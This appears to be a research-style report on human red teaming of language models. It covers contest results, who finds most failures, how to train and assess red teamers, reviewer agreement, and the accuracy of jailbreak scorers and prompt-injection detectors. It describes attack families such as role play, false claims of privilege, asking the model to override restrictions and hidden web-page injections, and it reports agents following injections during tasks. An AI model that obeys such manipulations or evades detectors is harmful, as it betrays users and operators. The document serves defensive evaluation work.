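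The practice prompts were anonymous, so we can't tell how the successes were spread among the players. Four of the winners, from universities in Sofia, Milan, New York and Arizona, became co-authors of the paper. Most entrants wrote their prompts by hand, but some of the strongest built tools to share prompts within a team, test them in bulk and shorten them. The scoring encouraged this, since shorter prompts earned more points and success against ChatGPT counted double. Politeness apparently did not help, because "please" was less common in successful prompts.

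The records also show how one discovery can spread. ChatGPT tended to add more text after the required phrase, and such answers did not count. One team realised that a very long input would leave room for only a short answer, and leaderboard scores rose sharply once this method was in use. Several teams independently solved another challenge by typing just one word and a colon, so the many entrants produced duplicate solutions as well as new ideas.

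The 2023 exercise at DEF CON, held in person over two and a half days, drew a different crowd. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* mentions 220 community college students and others from groups that often miss the early stages of a new technology. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 for grading. Graders accepted 2,702 of those, or 42.3%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%.

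That comes to 1.2 accepted submissions per person. The top three players had 21, 19 and 18, together only 2% of the total. Skill may still have been unevenly spread, because nobody had the chance to build up a large share. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives the time limit as 50 minutes for 21 tasks. Luck also played a part. Some of the eight models had little safety training while others had extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' final report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

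The same summary describes the most successful strategies as hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Participants asked for stories or role play, or spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with something false. Ordinary users do the same things innocently, and the model may give them a wrong answer because they seemed to want it. Crowds of non-specialists are well suited to finding such failures because they behave much as customers do.

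However, a crowd does not test all risks equally. The DEF CON participants held 2,350 conversations to find a hidden credit card number and only 275 about false information on citizens' rights. The card number was an obvious target, and a player could tell at once whether the attack had worked. An organiser who needs the duller risks tested will have to assign people to them or award more points for them. The contest format can also change what participants practise. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* welcomed the emphasis on process and rigour in DEF CON's 2024 exercise.

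### Do a few people find most of the failures?

The clearest evidence of how success is distributed comes from a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, which the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all 11. Those 72, 14% of the registrants, produced about 45% of the solutions. The 124 who solved ten or more produced about 74%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of a contest run by the security company Gray Swan.

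Bozdemir and colleagues also report that about 98% of active players solved the easiest challenge. But they count only players who solved something as active, so the percentage excludes everyone who tried and solved nothing. The final challenge separated players better. Of the 124 players with at least ten solutions, 73 solved it, compared with one of the 46 players with fewer solutions who tried it. The comparison is slightly circular because the final counts towards the ten, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

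So a minority finds most of the failures, especially the difficult ones. Similarly, outside experts broke an Anthropic filter that had withstood everyone in the company's bounty programme. The contest figures may understate how much one strong person can contribute, because a contest counts the same solution again for every player who finds it, while a developer needs to hear about a flaw only once. Any one of the 72 could have reported all 11 weaknesses alone.

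Recruiting many people helps when an employer can't tell in advance who is strong. About 4.5% of the Crucible users who tried brig1 solved it. An employer picking such users at random would need about 15 for an even chance of including someone who could solve it, and about 65 for a 95% chance. For a Crucible challenge that 54% of players solved, four people would be enough for a 95% chance. Like the calculation for repeated messages, this one assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. That assumption is safer for different people, though those who learned from the same forum may all fail in the same way.

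A crowd can also find more than one route to the same failure. In the HackerOne contest, some teams solved the final without using the feature the organisers expected them to exploit. A developer who saw only the expected solution might have fixed that feature and left the other route open.

It makes sense for most employers to hire a few people who can solve hard problems and occasionally bring in a larger group with assigned topics. To find the few, an employer can give applicants a small contest, with the same model and time limit for everyone. At least one task should be hard enough that most applicants fail, because easy tasks will not distinguish the strong applicants from the weak. Applicants should be free to write programs, and should hand over the complete log, including failed attempts, so the employer can see whether someone who succeeded at the fortieth message was learning from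 the first thirty-nine.

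## Whether the skill can be taught: experiments and courses

A contest can identify people who are already good at attacking models, but an employer who can't hire enough of them will want to train others. There appears to be no published randomised trial of training in AI red teaming. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with people of differing experience and from large workplace trials of training against fraudulent email.

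### Novices and self-taught experts

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) asked 92 people, recruited through social media and word of mouth, to make GPT-3.5 write a fake news story in as much detail as possible. All had used ChatGPT before. The researchers selected equal numbers of "novices", who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less on a scale of 1 to 10, and "experts", who rated it at 6 or more. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their attacks. Participants received an explanation of what a jailbreak is but no examples, and they could try as often as they liked.

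The experts were more likely than the novices to get detailed answers and to succeed several times, and some novices got only refusals. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. They did test whether ChatGPT's help made a difference and found no significant effect.

The novices' main problem was how they started. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing the forbidden request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and this never worked. Almost half of the novices then made small changes, such as asking the model to override its restrictions, but these failed too. Of the experts, 41 adapted existing jailbreaks. Much of the experts' advantage therefore seems to have come from knowing what other people had tried. A trainer could teach this in an afternoon, though it would soon go out of date.

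The researchers also had a language model repeatedly rewrite 766 failed attempts. It added demands that the target not refuse, obscured the sensitive part of the request, or asked for more detail. Within 100 rounds each, 729 of the attempts worked. This suggests that most of the failures lacked only a few standard techniques, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach them. But few beginners would rewrite one idea 100 times, so some of the improvement probably came from the number of rewrites.

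The experiment can't show how people without technical training perform, because participants rated their knowledge of jailbreaking, not computing. A programmer who had never tried a jailbreak counted as a novice, and someone with no technical training could have counted as an expert. The researchers acknowledge that self-ratings are subjective and that few participants rated themselves 8 or above. People who knew more about jailbreaking may also have been more motivated and tried harder. Nobody received any lessons, so the link between knowledge and success doesn't prove that teaching people about jailbreaking would make them better at it.

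For some harms, knowledge of the harm itself may also help testers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 45-minute sessions with 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped. They made 82 attempts to draw harmful answers from a model, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. Their prompts averaged 17 words and their attacks about seven exchanges, so they mostly succeeded through conversation rather than elaborate prompts. The 63% success rate isn't comparable with results on forbidden instructions, because a model may voice a stereotype without anyone having to overcome a refusal. Still, an employer testing for this kind of harm might do better to recruit people who know it well and teach them the basics of attack than to recruit skilled attackers and teach them about the harm.

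### When to show examples

Trainers have to decide whether to give beginners examples of successful attacks. In the fake-news experiment, the novices had seen fewer jailbreaks than the experts, and their prompts were more varied. The experts often reused keywords and character names from well-known jailbreaks. Some novices invented a type of disguise the researchers had not seen before, presenting the request as a way to protect people. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

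In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, instructions that contained examples led to more successful attacks. However, a language model carried out those attacks, and it may copy an example more readily than a person would. The attack success rate also counts every success equally, even when attacks reuse the same idea, so it can't show whether examples make attacks less varied. It is therefore uncertain whether the result applies to templates for human beginners.

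Templates already differ widely. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used human red teamers. Some instructions just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues also cite psychological research in which telling people to be creative helped them produce ideas, though how much depended on the task's other constraints.

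A small user study in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that examples can help people who have already made their own attempts. Eleven participants saw software-written variations on attack prompts, some in the style of a named attack type and others in the voice of an invented person. One participant said that seeing a named style in a rewritten prompt helped them understand how to write better variations. Another found the less realistic ones usefully provocative. All eleven built on the software's suggestions, and some of the resulting attacks succeeded. The participants may also have improved simply through practice.

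These results suggest showing examples after a first attempt, though nobody seems to have compared this order with the alternatives. Suppose a trainee spends twenty minutes trying to get the school's homework tutor to give a finished answer, and writes down every idea. The trainer then shows the trainee the play in which a teacher reads out the solution, and asks for a successful attack that is not a play. A trainee who tries a diary or a marking guide has understood why the play worked, while one who tries a film script may have learned only to copy its format.

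### What phishing trials suggest about recognition

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or give away a password. Recognising one is a little like recognising a jailbreak, because in both cases the writer has hidden their purpose in ordinary text. Researchers have tested phishing training on far more people than any AI red-teaming study has involved.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email they had received. In the control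 group, those who clicked saw only an error message.

Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. If the ten emails are weighted equally, the click rate was about 12.0% with training and 13.8% without. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy.

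One reason for the small effect is that many people in the training groups received no training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and fewer than 10% of employees clicked in the first month. Those who saw it rarely paid attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues warn that these people may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed more of the static training clicked more often later.

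The hospital also required an annual security course with videos and quizzes. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. This is limited evidence against the course, because comparing employees by how recently they took it would miss any lasting benefit from the first time.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier trial, had even less encouraging results. It followed about 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and offered half of them optional training when they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The trial did not test compulsory training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller trial, found that training helped slightly, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just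 as well. The main benefit may therefore come from reminding people about phishing rather than teaching them. The trial also found signs that training made some employees overconfident.

These trials probably understate what training could do for a professional reviewer of transcripts. Hospital staff read email between other tasks, and ten seconds on a web page is very little training. Reading transcripts is a reviewer's main job, and an employer can require reviewers to finish their training. However, a reviewer's job is harder in that they must also avoid flagging harmless transcripts. The phishing trials counted how often people fell for an attack, but not how often they mistook a genuine email for a fake, so a reviewer judged the same way could get a perfect score by flagging every transcript as a jailbreak.

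The trials are more useful as a guide to testing a course. According to Ho and colleagues, earlier studies of awareness courses mostly found that training worked, but they relied largely on quizzes taken by students in laboratories. In some of these studies, scores rose immediately after training but fell back within four or five months, and in one study within a month. An exam at the end of a course is therefore a poor measure of how well people will do the job later.

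The emails differed widely in difficulty, and transcripts may too. A trainer who gives reviewers one set of transcripts before a course and another set afterwards may see a big improvement simply because the second set was easier. Giving both sets to a few people who haven't taken the course would show whether it was.

### Courses for specialists and beginners

In October 2026, the security company SpecterOps and OpenAI launched a course called *Adversary Intelligence: LLM Tradecraft*. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* that it has eight hours of content, including practical exercises, for people who already work in security. One part covers how language models and agents (models that operate other software to carry out a task) work, and how to assess their design. Another covers attacks, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and weaknesses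 in the surrounding infrastructure. A third teaches people to use AI for defensive work, such as planning for likely attackers and analysing programs without their source code. Participants get 30 days of access to the material and a separate 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

If the three parts are equally long, participants spend less than three hours on attacks against AI systems. That may be enough for a penetration tester who needs to know how language models differ from other software, but it leaves little time to practise on difficult targets. Lagonsin mentions no exam and no evidence that graduates perform better, though the course had probably launched too recently to have any. His list of topics also omits judging how harmful an answer is and writing up a finding, so an employer would have to teach those separately.

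Beginners need a gentler introduction. *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) describes a three-hour conference tutorial that requires no previous knowledge. The first ninety minutes cover the risks of AI models, attack strategies and tools. Participants then practise for an hour. Pairs attack a model in any way they like and then look for one particular risk, after which larger groups attack freely. After each round, everyone discusses which techniques worked. The last half hour covers problems that red teaming can't solve.

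In Nagireddy and colleagues' tutorial, participants attack for about 15 minutes at a time and then stop for about as long, which is meant to limit fatigue and encourage discussion. This leaves perhaps half an hour for attacks. The organisers had run the tutorial twice before and said that the audience's engagement was the highlight of both events, but they give no results on what people learned. The format is a reasonable custom, but nobody has shown that it is better than, say, two hours of uninterrupted practice.

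Xi, Shao and colleagues run an international student contest that offers a useful model for assessment (*AI In Cybersecurity Education*, 2026). Teams use AI to solve conventional hacking puzzles, with separate tracks for classes and experts. They must submit complete logs, and they get no points for a puzzle if the log gives the correct flag without showing how they found it. In 2025, solved puzzles counted for 30% of the score, creativity for 50% and presentation for 20%.

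A red-teaming course could mark logs in the same way. Someone who tested sensible guesses against a very well-protected model would then get more credit than someone who succeeded by pasting in a published jailbreak. But creativity is harder to mark consistently than a flag, so two people should mark each log independently. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that teachers lack validated designs for contests that allow AI, and have changed their own marking scheme every year.

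The same reasoning helps an employer decide how much weight to give a certificate. If the exam consisted of multiple-choice questions about types of attack, the certificate shows that the applicant knows the vocabulary. An exam that gave candidates a few hours with an unfamiliar system and required a log and a written finding is similar to the trial task an employer might set anyway. Neither certificate shows that the course made the applicant better, because people who were already good are probably more likely to enrol and to pass.

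### Training on the job

Most people may not learn this kind of work through formal courses. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) surveyed 29 people who had attempted puzzles from Austria's national hacking contest. Of these, 93% had learned by self-study, 55% through formal education and 31% on the job. The researchers recruited them through the contest's online chat group, so people who tried self-study and gave up are probably missing. Even so, the survey suggests that a team should give trainees time alone with a model as well as lessons.

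Schachner and Wachter also studied one of themselves, a computer science student with no hacking experience, as she worked through contest puzzles with an AI agent for almost a year. She found that the agent gave her structure and an overview of an unfamiliar field, but also raised problems of trust and dependency. The paper cites another study in which people who used AI for a programming task learned less and saved little time. This is limited evidence for a rule, but it seems wise to have new red teamers attack by hand for a while before they get automated tools.

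Paired sessions are probably the easiest form of training to arrange. One person types while the other suggests ideas and keeps notes, and they swap roles every 15 minutes. This practice is based on custom. The conference tutorial uses it, and the early red teamers Inie and colleagues interviewed said they learned mostly from each other, but neither source compares pairs with people working alone. Pairing makes most sense when the partners know different things. If the pharmacy chain sat its novelist next to a pharmacist, the novelist would learn why the ibuprofen answer was the serious one, and the pharmacist would learn how to get past a refusal. Two people with the same background may just reinforce each other's habits.

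Trainees can also practise on retired findings, meaning failures the developer has already fixed. To practise recognition, a trainee reads the old transcripts mixed with harmless ones, decides which contain attacks and how serious they are, and then compares these verdicts with the originals. The harmless transcripts should include some that look suspicious, or the trainee will learn to flag anything odd. To practise attacking, the trainee gets the rule the model broke and, if the team still has access to it, the old version of the model. After a fixed time, the trainer reveals the attack that worked.

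This exercise is based on the idea that people learn by making a decision and getting immediate feedback. Phishing training used the same idea and worked well in laboratory studies, but much less well in the hospital. Red-team trainees would at least judge every transcript and then see the answer, whereas most hospital staff saw no training page in any given month. No trial has established whether this is enough to make the training effective. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that treats scenario libraries as an opportunity to support red teamers, so such libraries were evidently not yet standard.

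There is even less evidence for having attackers and defenders swap roles, but the reasoning is plausible. Attackers who spend a week reviewing flagged conversations will see how many innocent users write things that look like attacks, and reviewers who spend a week attacking will learn what an attack looks like before it works, which should help them spot one early. The swap should be temporary, or the attackers may start trying attacks that the defenders have already prepared for, a habit that Ren and colleagues heard about.

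The evidence for refreshers is better, though still indirect. Inie and colleagues found that attacks could stop working within a week as developers changed their models, and the phishing research suggests that knowledge from a single course fades within months. A yearly course would therefore be too infrequent. A team could instead hold a short session whenever the model or its filters change, and every few months if nothing has changed. At each session, members would try their old attacks on the current version, remove from the training material any that no longer work, and look for variations that do.

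A team can produce better evidence itself by staggering its training. It would randomly choose half of its new recruits to take a course in their first month, test everyone at the end of the second, and then train the other half. Most teams are too small to learn much from one round. If each person attempts a single task, and the course raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, a trial would need about 90 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Giving each person several tasks would reduce that number, and employers that used the same tasks could pool their results. A contest platform with thousands of users could run the trial more easily by showing a lesson to a random half of its newcomers and comparing how many challenges each half then solved.

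## How reliably people and software recognise an attack

Any test of a course or an applicant needs somebody to score the results. For most transcripts, the scorer has to judge whether the user was trying to break the rules, which family of technique they used, whether it worked, and how serious the result was.

### One opening message, three kinds of pupil

Suppose a pupil tells the school's AI homework tutor, "I got 48 for question 6. Is that right?" The tutor replies that it isn't and suggests checking the second step. The transcript so far doesn't show what the pupil intends, because an honest pupil and one who wants the answer without doing the work would write the same message.

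The next few turns usually show which pupil is honest. An honest pupil goes back to the second step, types out the working and asks where it goes wrong. The other pupil ignores the hint and asks whether the answer is 60, then whether it is higher or lower than 55. After a few more questions he has the answer, although the tutor never volunteered it. Honest pupils guess too, so no single message is enough to identify him, and the sign to look for is that he makes no use of the help he gets.

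A third pupil asks for a hint, then a more detailed hint, until the hints add up to a full solution. She may be exploiting the tutor or she may be stuck. A reviewer can't tell which from the transcript, so "unclear" needs to be an available answer. Some attackers will also know what reviewers look for and paste in fake working.

The four judgements can differ for the same conversation. The guessing pupil was adversarial, his technique was to ask for a little at a time, and the harm was trivial. Whether he succeeded is debatable, because a reviewer who reads the rule literally could say the tutor never gave a finished answer. If the tutor had told the honest pupil the answer, it would have broken its rule with no attacker involved. Judging intent is mainly a problem for monitoring teams, since every user in a red team's own transcripts is an attacker.

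### How often reviewers agree

Nobody can look up the correct label for most transcripts, so researchers ask several people to label them independently and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

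A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of the same 100 transcripts and give the same verdict on 80. If they had flagged at random, both would flag a given transcript 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The low score reflects a real problem, because the reviewers both flagged only 10 transcripts and disagreed on 20.

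Kappa also depends on how common the flags are. If each reviewer had flagged 50 transcripts and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack models, then had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations. The reviewers rated, from 0 to 4, how well the attacker had done at making the assistant "say something bad". Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.32 with the attackers' ratings of their own work included. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings. The last increase suggests that attackers judged their own results somewhat differently from the reviewers.

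Newer sets report much higher agreement. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators applied a written definition of success to 100 answers and reached a kappa of 0.86. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, two people read a fifth of the 600 labelled attempts and reached a kappa of 0.80. Two other papers report raw percentages, which aren't comparable with kappas. Two experts in *GuidedBench* (2025) gave the same verdict on 93% of 700 cases. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts gave identical labels to 91% of 100 conversations, but they judged only the model's last answer and so could have missed harm spread over several replies.

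Part of the improvement probably comes from asking a narrower question, since it is easier to agree on whether an answer fulfils a specific request than on whether it is "bad". The choice of cases matters as much. In *JALMBench* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, two graduate students reached a kappa of 0.96. They judged one apparent success and one apparent failure for each combination of attack and model, so few cases were borderline.

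By contrast, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) deliberately included many hard cases. An automated grader judged each response five times, and its verdicts conflicted on 341 responses. A human annotator agreed with the grader's overall verdict on 56% of these, which is about chance level (kappa 0.01). But the annotator was largely consistent, repeating the earlier verdict on 115 of 124 responses labelled again after an interval (kappa 0.80). A reviewer can therefore be consistent and still apply a different standard from the grader's. A team measuring its reviewers' reliability should use its own doubtful cases, because clear ones will overstate it.

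High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, either. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge some of the answers, and two people who know no chemistry could both label a nonsensical recipe dangerous. Timm and colleagues' labellers were red-teaming staff, not subject experts, so their agreement of 0.80 shows only that they applied the same standard. This is one reason to have subject experts on staff or on call.

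### Successes that contain nothing useful

Early researchers often counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. This test is easy to apply but overcounts successes, because a model can answer without refusing and still give an attacker nothing useful. It may repeat the question at length, be no more specific than an encyclopaedia, drift off the subject or make things up. When Ganguli and colleagues checked personal data that their models had apparently leaked, they found that some of the addresses were invented.

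A dataset built for *JailMeter* contains 330 answers that jailbreaks drew from GPT-4o mini. None were refusals, but human labellers counted only 73 as real successes. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a total four and a half times as high.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated scorers on those 330 answers and on another 400. One, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, asks a language model for a single overall verdict. It agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the 330 answers, but a scorer that called every attack a failure would have agreed on 78%. Its error rates imply that it counted 85 attacks as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes.

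The best scorer, JADES, breaks the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and marks how well the answer covers each. By the same arithmetic, it counted 10 false successes and missed six real ones. StrongReject, which came second, checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Mu concludes that scorers do better when they break the verdict into parts. The developers of JADES created the 400-answer dataset, which may have favoured it, but JADES also came first on the dataset its rivals had made, so that can't fully explain its lead. Both datasets contain only English.

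Human reviewers could work the same way. Before anyone reads an answer, a subject expert would list what a useful answer must contain, and other reviewers would check for each item. The expert would write the list only once, and the reviewers would no longer have to guess whether an answer that sounds technical is dangerous.

Automated scorers can also undercount. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a classifier built for the task found 97% of the successful jailbreaks among 596 human-labelled answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. Three general chat models used as judges were right in 81% to 94% of the cases they flagged, but found 6% to 65% of the successful jailbreaks. Harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the annotator counted 494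 breaches in a sample where the automated graders had counted 402.

The choice of scorer can decide which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak with a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when measured with a rule-based scorer. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Repeated attempts make false successes more likely. Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any answer it produces. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of failures, and its mistakes are independent, 100 failed attempts produce at least one false success 98% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged answers before declaring a success, and multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that are real successes). In one of its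 comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction.

Correcting for precision alone can go too far, however, because it ignores the successes the judge missed. On Mu's 330 answers, JailbreakBench's scorer gives a success rate of 25.8%, compared with a true rate of 22.1%. Multiplying by precision lowers the figure to 16.7%, which is further from the true rate. Dividing that result by the share of real successes the judge finds gives 22.1%. A team can estimate both corrections if people label a random sample of the answers, including some the judge did not count as successes.

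A team can put each finding through several checks in a row. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), a jailbreak counted only if the red teamer who produced it, a second person and an automated classifier all labelled it harmful. This removes many false successes but will also lose some real ones, so it is better suited to a team about to make an expensive repair than to one still exploring.

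### Does it help to know the techniques?

Reviewers who look for attackers as well as harmful answers might do better if they knew the common attack techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on software. For the study, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They worked mostly in Italian on nine tasks, such as getting the model to show gender bias or reveal a hidden word. Their attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations.

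The researchers labelled the conversations by hand, using a taxonomy of seven families:

- role play and fiction
- false claims to special privileges
- persuasion
- overloading the model with complicated or distracting tasks
- disguising the text, for example by encoding or misspelling it
- giving the model conflicting goals
- "data poisoning", which here means planting false facts or bad examples earlier in the same conversation

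Most conversations received more than one label, and role play and fiction appeared in 51% of them. Data poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.2%, while students who just asked for what they wanted succeeded 6.4% of the time.

For the detection test, Giarrusso and colleagues chose 91 successful conversations. They left out attacks on hidden words and instructions because they considered intent too subjective in those cases. GPT-5 received only the user's messages and classified whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 60 of the 91 attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the taxonomy, it detected 13 attempts it had previously missed, but missed two it had previously detected. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

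The improvement is therefore probably real, but the long list of tricks may have made GPT-5 more suspicious rather than better at telling attacks from harmless conversations. Like the phishing trials, the test didn't count false alarms, because all 91 conversations were attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms the less serious error because they only block harmless prompts, but that is hard to accept for a system whose users are nearly all harmless. They had also refined the taxonomy using these same conversations, so it may fit new ones less well.

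GPT-5 was much worse at naming the technique. It had the whole conversation up to the model's last answer, yet on average it found only 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. At the next level of detail, the figures were 14% and 20%. Technique labels can help developers find similar attacks, but on this evidence software is too unreliable to assign them. Fixed lists also leave gaps. When Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to tag each conversation with the type of harm, "Other" was a common choice.

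### Detectors that flag harmless pages

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured false alarms in detecting prompt injection. Several of them work for Perplexity, whose AI browser agent reads web pages for its users. They collected injections that the agent had encountered on real websites and built 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the injection, so a detector can't tell them apart by topic.

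Among the models that worked from a written prompt, GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score. It flagged between 13.82% and 15.10% of the clean pages, depending on the text format, and its accuracy figures imply that it caught about 96% of the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only about 4% of clean pages but caught fewer than 81% of the attacks. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on other pairs from the same collection did better than either model, although training on such similar pages gave it an advantage.

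All these figures may be optimistic, because the test would have left out any injection that most models fail to recognise. Chen and colleagues asked three leading models to vote twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and kept only pages with at least four positive votes out of six.

Fifteen of the models also worked as agents, carrying out a user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged the page as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on nearly 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on about 2%. A model can evidently recognise an injection when detection is its only task and still follow it during another task. This is a reason to run detection as a separate step that can stop the agent.

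An agent can follow an injection without giving the attacker what they wanted. The figure for Sonnet 5 is based on another model's assessment of whether Sonnet 5 had followed the injection. In a separate test of 1,024 tasks, Chen and colleagues defined each attack's goal in advance and checked whether the agent had met it. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 only 2% of the time, rising to 31% when software could keep revising them. The two tests differed in other ways too, but many of the injections that Sonnet 5 "followed" probably achieved little.

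### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, because it wrongly flags a small share of a very large number of harmless conversations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Of its 2,088 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 4%.

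The same calculation can be applied to the detectors in *BrowseSafe++*, using their results on pages in HTML:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' trained detector | 98.0% | 1.4% | 6.8% |

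In Perplexity's own data, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million different pages that a classifier or keyword rules had marked as suspicious, and their vote confirmed an injection in 5.3% of them. They had deliberately made the initial selection broad, but the example's 4% is clearly plausible.

An operator can set a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) measured how many attacks various detectors caught when allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. One of the strongest caught 74% of attacks in material similar to its training data but 34% in a broader set of unfamiliar prompts. LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner, caught none in a set whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". No detector was best on every set, so an operator has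 to test candidates on its own traffic.

The detector in the invented example could flag only about 0.09% of harmless conversations if half its alarms were to be correct. Anthropic's newest filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so such low rates are possible, but few of the detectors described here come close.

### What reviewers need to practise

Human reviewers usually see what a detector has flagged, so most of what they read is harmless. Suppose they go through the 2,088 alarms in the example, recognise 90% of the attacks and clear 90% of the harmless cases. They will confirm 81 attacks and accuse about 200 innocent users. If they clear 98% of the harmless cases, they will accuse only 40. Even this calculation assumes that reviewers and detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a conversation that the software misjudged may well fool a person too.

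So reviewers most need to learn to clear harmless conversations that look suspicious. A practice set in which half the transcripts are attacks would teach them to expect far too many attacks. One in 25 would be closer to what they will see in this example, and the trainer should report missed attacks and false accusations separately. Matched pairs, as in *BrowseSafe++*, would also help. A trainee could read two versions of the homework conversation that are identical until the fourth message, then say which turn changed the verdict and why.

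Scale AI's *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) also recommends scoring the request and the answer separately. Graders score the request before they see the model's response, because a dangerous answer makes the prompt look malicious in hindsight and a harmless one makes it look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target. The two scores together determine how serious the finding is.

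Scale sells red teaming to AI developers and governments, and it offers no evidence that graders who follow this order agree more often. The reasoning is still plausible, and the order takes little extra time. In the pharmacy example, a customer on warfarin asks about a sore knee, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen. A grader who read that answer first might suspect the customer's motives. Separate scores let the grader mark the request as innocent and the answer as dangerous.

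The pharmacy also shows where Scale's way of combining the scores fails. Scale rates the same working scanner as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and as a critical one if the user named a target. This makes sense when the user may cause the harm, but when the user is the likely victim, an innocent request makes the failure worse because ordinary customers will make such requests every day.

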